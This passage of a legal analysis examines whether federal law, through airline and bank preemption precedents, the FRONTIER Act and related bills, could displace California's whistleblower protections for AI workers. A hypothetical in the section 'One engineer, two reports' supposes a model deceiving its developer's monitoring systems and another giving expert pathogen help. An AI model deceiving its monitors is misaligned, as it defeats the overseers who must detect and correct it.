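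The court also held that federal law preempted her claim over the reports. In 2000, Congress had created a federal complaint process for airline whistleblowers without mentioning preemption. The court took this silence as evidence that state claims were preempted, reasoning that Congress knew how broad the 1978 clause was and would have addressed preemption only if it had wanted state claims to survive. Botz also pointed to an old savings clause for "other remedies provided by law". This argument failed because the Supreme Court had already called the clause a relic of the time before deregulation and refused to let it undercut the newer preemption clause.

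A year later, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite result on safety reports in *Branche v. Airtran Airways* (2003), though it called the question close. Michael Branche, an aircraft inspector in Tampa, had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that unqualified staff had tested an overheating engine by running it at high power. Airtran fired him three weeks later, supposedly for falsifying his time card. The court allowed his claim under Florida's whistleblower statute, reasoning that the 1978 act was meant to protect competition and that airlines do not compete for passengers on safety. The Third Circuit agreed in *Gary v. Air Group* (2005), as did the Ninth Circuit in *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2010).

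The full Eighth Circuit reconsidered *Botz* in *Watson v. Air Methods Corporation* (2017) and reversed its position. John Watson, a flight paramedic, said his employer had fired him for reporting, among other things, a pilot who made cell phone videos in flight and another who tried to take off with ice on the aircraft. The court applied no presumption against preemption, because the preemption clause was express, but still held that federal law did not preempt Watson's claim. It reasoned that a ruling for him would not require the airline to change how it flew, and that a report was likely to lead to an investigation rather than the grounding of a plane. The court distinguished laws about how an airline performs its service from laws about how it behaves as an employer. It also abandoned *Botz*'s reading of Congress's silence.

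*Watson* overruled *Botz* only on reports made after the event, so *Botz*'s ruling on refusals to fly still stands in the Eighth Circuit. The court declined to decide whether federal aviation law impliedly preempted Watson's claim, because the airline had raised the point too late.

Federal preemption has already defeated a worker who sued under California's own whistleblower statute, section 1102.5. Martin Ventress, a flight engineer, alleged that Japan Airlines had ended his employment because he reported safety violations, according to Proskauer's summary of the 2010 ruling in his case. That ruling held that his claims were not expressly preempted. But in 2014, the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Aviation Act impliedly preempted them, because deciding them would have required a court to judge whether a pilot was medically fit to fly. Field preemption can therefore block a claim under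 a general employment law when the claim depends on a safety question that Congress has left to federal regulators.

National banks have a more direct preemption defense than airlines do. The National Bank Act lets a national bank dismiss its officers "at pleasure". In *Wiersum v. U.S. Bank* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit held that this power preempted a bank vice president's claim under Florida's whistleblower statute, the same statute that had protected Branche. A state rule against firing whistleblowers directly restricts the bank's federal power to fire, while it is only remotely connected to the price of a plane ticket. The bank clause covers only officers, so it gives no similar defense against a claim by an ordinary teller.

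### Applying the cases to AI

Lawyers who write about AI whistleblowers tend to take the overlap between federal and state law for granted and focus on the gaps. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg present Sarbanes-Oxley and state anti-retaliation laws as possible protections for AI workers, but do not discuss savings clauses or preemption precedents. Broad-Cavanagh likewise looks to state law where Sarbanes-Oxley falls short. The Institute for Law & AI favors a federal statute partly because it would remove the need for an "inconsistent patchwork of state protections". This is a policy argument, not a claim that federal law already displaces state law. Extending the nuclear and airline cases to SB 53 is therefore an inference.

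The comparison with GE favors California for now. GE lost even though a federal agency regulated nuclear safety and a Supreme Court opinion said Congress had occupied that field. AI labs have no such agency or opinion to cite, and no federal statute gives them a right to dismiss employees at pleasure.

If Congress put a federal agency in charge of AI safety, section 1107.1 would be more vulnerable to preemption than English's claim was. The Court thought North Carolina's tort law clearly had no safety motive, but California passed section 1107.1 as part of an AI safety act. California could reply that the section's immediate purpose is to protect employees, as the Court said of section 210. A lab might also use the argument that defeated Ventress, that a state court should not decide whether a model is dangerous. The employee could fairly respond that section 1107.1 requires only reasonable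 cause to believe the danger exists, but the court would still have to examine the evidence about the model.

Under an express preemption clause modeled on the airline act, *Watson* would help employees, because a ban on retaliation governs how a lab behaves as an employer. But the state laws in the airline cases applied to employers in general. In *Branche*, the airline had to show a significant effect on its services because Florida's statute didn't mention them. The Supreme Court has read the airline clause to cover state laws that refer to the protected subject as well as those that affect it. That reading would raise a problem for section 1107.1, which, unlike section 1102.5, explicitly refers to frontier developers.

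*Botz* matters less. A lab could compare a researcher who refuses illegal work on a model, as section 1102.5 allows, to a flight attendant who refuses to fly, but it would struggle to show the same disruption because it can usually give the work to someone else without canceling anything.

None of these cases would stop Congress from ending the overlap between federal and state protections. The savings clauses in Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank prevent only their own sections from diminishing state rights, so they would not protect a state law from a later AI statute. English won because Congress had not clearly displaced her state claim, and the Court never suggested that Congress lacked the power to do so.

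## What Congress could displace by statute

Few people in this debate deny that Congress can preempt many state AI laws. The largest developers sell the same models in every state, so Congress can regulate them under its power over interstate commerce. Even committed opponents of preemption tend to direct their legal objections at the executive branch. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote in December 2025 that the president "does not have the authority" to ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

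The Constitution limits how Congress can displace state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass laws. A preemption clause has to regulate private parties, by imposing duties on them or giving them rights. The Court said the Airline Deregulation Act's preemption clause passes this test, even though it is worded like a command to the states, because in effect it gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. A clause that freed AI developers from certain state rules would probably pass too. Whether it would also remove a whistleblower's protection depends on its wording, which differs a lot among the proposals so far.

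### The moratorium and the White House framework

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The House's version would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have preempted every state AI law that wasn't generally applicable and replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

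On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework only makes recommendations, so it displaces no state law unless Congress acts on it.

### "Generally applicable" laws

Preemption proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) warns that experts barely agree on what that means. He is sure only that such a law does not single out AI, so SB 53 would probably not qualify. Other laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, are harder to classify. That act bans unauthorized commercial copying of a musician's voice by any technology, but legislators clearly passed it because of AI. Bullock found no case that helps much in predicting how courts would treat a law like that, and he expects courts to disagree.

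Bullock was writing about state AI laws in general, so applying his point to whistleblower clauses is an inference. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code should easily pass the test because it covers every industry and does not refer to AI. Section 1107.1 would probably fail because it binds only frontier developers. California could argue that the section merely extends an old rule against retaliation to a new kind of report, but the state would still have to explain why only AI companies must obey it.

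Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if their employer has broken no law. The statute applies to every industry, so even if a federal act displaced California's AI-specific clause, the New York law could still protect a researcher there who reports a dangerous model.

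A law that fails this test is not automatically preempted, however, because the exemption matters only if the preemption clause covers the law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect workers without displacing any state law. The bill has no preemption clause. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it also has no savings clause, but under *English v. General Electric* a federal remedy for retaliation doesn't ordinarily displace state remedies.

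The bill would protect workers who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law related to AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover contractors, whom both California sections leave out, and wouldn't require a threat to more than 50 people. A worker who wins would get double back pay, and an employer couldn't force the dispute into arbitration.

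State law would still protect some reports that the bill doesn't. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, notes that the bill does not protect an employee who reports a breach of a state law such as SB 53. It also criticizes the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law uses. A worker might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Section 1107.1 has no such requirement. An AI worker in California would therefore be better off with both laws than with either alone.

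### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined a federal whistleblower protection with preemption. Obernolte also sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

Section 113 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) borrows most of Grassley's text but narrows the definition of an "AI violation" to violations of federal law. Bullock concludes that the section protects only workers who report such violations, and says this adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect those reports. He may be underestimating the section, which also covers contractors, doubles back pay and bars forced arbitration.

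The draft may also protect more reports than Bullock says. Section 113 extends to "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees. As Gitau and colleagues explain in their analysis of Grassley's bill, that statute protects reports of substantial and specific dangers and of violations of any state or federal law. A private-sector AI worker could argue that section 113 protects the same reports. The employer would reply that those paragraphs apply only to government employees and applicants. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office supports the employer, since it mentions only violations of "federal AI law". Bullock is probably right about what the drafters intended, but the wording is open to dispute.

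Section 121 would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempts laws of general applicability, so section 1102.5 would be safe. It also preserves state common-law remedies, which should include the claim for wrongful discharge.

There is also a good argument that the draft would not preempt section 1107.1. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as training it, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe to release, and firing an engineer is not that kind of activity. But Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent to follow. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office thinks whistleblower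 standards are better implemented at the federal level. A lab could cite that as evidence that section 113 was meant to replace state protections, though a court would give more weight to the text.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which dropped the whistleblower section. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Trahan's office issued in July lists no ban on retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue to report violations.

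The bill's preemption clause, section 9, bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Risk transparency**, meaning disclosure "by a developer" to a state, the public or any other person about catastrophic risks and how it manages them.
- **Outside auditing** of how a developer manages those risks.
- **Incident reporting** "by a developer" to a government body.

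Section 9 exempts generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". This exemption covers section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1, which therefore survives only if it imposes no new substantive obligation in any of the three areas. No court has interpreted this language, so what follows is a reading of the text.

California's best argument relies on the words "by a developer". When an engineer reports her employer to the attorney general, the developer is not disclosing anything, and it may well have wanted the information kept secret. Section 1107.1 forbids the company to punish her, but doesn't require it to publish or report anything. The July summary also supports California's argument, because it says section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", and protecting whistleblowers is not among those functions.

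A lab would stress the words "with respect to", which could reach beyond laws that directly require disclosure. Courts have read the similar phrase "related to" broadly in the airline statute. The lab could argue that a right to report catastrophic risks is closely connected to disclosure of those risks. It could also cite the summary, which lists SB 53, the bill that contains section 1107.1, among the laws section 9 targets.

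The ban on retaliation would probably survive, because the lab's reading makes the words "by a developer" almost redundant. The internal reporting process that section 1107.1 requires of large developers is more vulnerable. A company must give an anonymous whistleblower monthly updates on its investigation and its response. If the report is about a catastrophic risk, such an update closely resembles a disclosure by a developer to an "other person" about how it manages that risk. A court could strike down this duty and leave the ban on retaliation in place, since SB 53 is severable.

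The word "new" is ambiguous too. A court would more likely read it to mean obligations beyond those in federal law, because section 9 also bars states from *enforcing* new obligations and, according to the summary, is aimed at laws that already exist. If "new" instead means obligations that states create after the federal act, SB 53 would be untouched.

Even if section 9 doesn't cover the ban on retaliation, a lab could argue for implied preemption, because the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to oversee frontier developers. When a statute lists the subjects it preempts, courts usually infer that Congress left other subjects to the states, but that inference isn't conclusive.

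### Fewer violations to report

In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups warned that Congress could indirectly weaken section 1102.5 by displacing state safety duties, because employees would then have fewer violations to report.

New federal duties could make up for the loss. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. In one respect, it would give employees more to report than SB 53 does. California counts unauthorized access to model weights, or loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, while the federal bill has no such condition.

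Preemption would take effect at once, as ARI points out, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. An employee who discovered during that year that her company was ignoring its own safety framework might have no violation to report under either law. The bill sets no expiration date for preemption. Because the bill contains no whistleblower protections of its own, workers who report breaches of the new federal duties would depend on whatever their state's general whistleblower law covers.

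Supporters of a single national standard argue that dozens of different state rules slow the industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

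Bullock gives a better reason for federal law, that the federal government can do things states can't, such as write detailed rules and license auditors. California, by contrast, has no realistic way to make xAI publish more than the cursory safety framework that satisfies SB 53. Bullock thinks it would be reasonable to trade state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He opposed the June draft because its preemption went much further.

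Neither argument gives Congress much reason to displace a ban on retaliation, since a company can obey the ban without changing its models. Under Bullock's trade, Congress would displace state whistleblower clauses only if it enacted an equivalent federal clause, and the July bill didn't include one.

### One engineer, two reports

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California is a covered employee because she is responsible for responding to critical safety incidents. She learns that a model deceived the company's monitoring systems in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, and that the company failed to tell the state within 15 days. She reports this to California's attorney general. The company fires her after she also reports, a month later, that its newest model can give expert-level help in making a pathogen. That model breaks no law, and the company has filed all the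 required paperwork.

Current California law protects her for both reports. The missed deadline violates SB 53, so sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 both cover her first report. Only section 1107.1 covers the second, because the danger she describes isn't illegal.

If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, California could no longer enforce its own deadline. But the model's deception would also be a critical safety incident under federal law. If the company had reported it to neither California nor the Commerce Department, section 1102.5 would protect her first report because it disclosed a federal violation. If the company had told Commerce but not California, there would be no enforceable violation for her to disclose. She could still argue that she had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the law, but that argument would weaken as the effect of the federal act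 became widely known. Protection for her second report would depend on whether section 1107.1 survived, because the federal act has no substitute for it.

A broad moratorium like the House's 2025 version would be worse for her first report. It would suspend California's incident-reporting rule without creating a federal one. Section 1102.5 would remain in force, but the company would have broken no enforceable rule unless its silence violated some other law, such as the ban on securities fraud. Her second report might do better, because the moratorium covered laws regulating AI models and systems, and she could argue that section 1107.1 regulates employers instead. If a court disagreed, the exemption for generally applicable laws probably wouldn't save her claim.

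### The November revision

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The update replaces section 9's ban with what she calls "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public more than the bill does would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the full text had still not been released.

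Coverage of the bill mentions no new federal protection for whistleblowers, but a federal floor would still help them by leaving more protective state laws in place. If the bill still has no ban on retaliation, section 1107.1 is more protective than the federal rule almost by definition. Stricter state safety duties would also survive, so employees could keep reporting violations of them under section 1102.5. Much would depend on who decides which law is more protective, and on whether they compare whole statutes or individual provisions. SB 53 has a whistleblower clause but defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the bill does, so a comparison of whole statutes could go either way.

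Industry has less to gain from a floor, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. It is unclear whether CCIA would accept one.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Trahan's party will control the next House, which improves the odds of a federal floor, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
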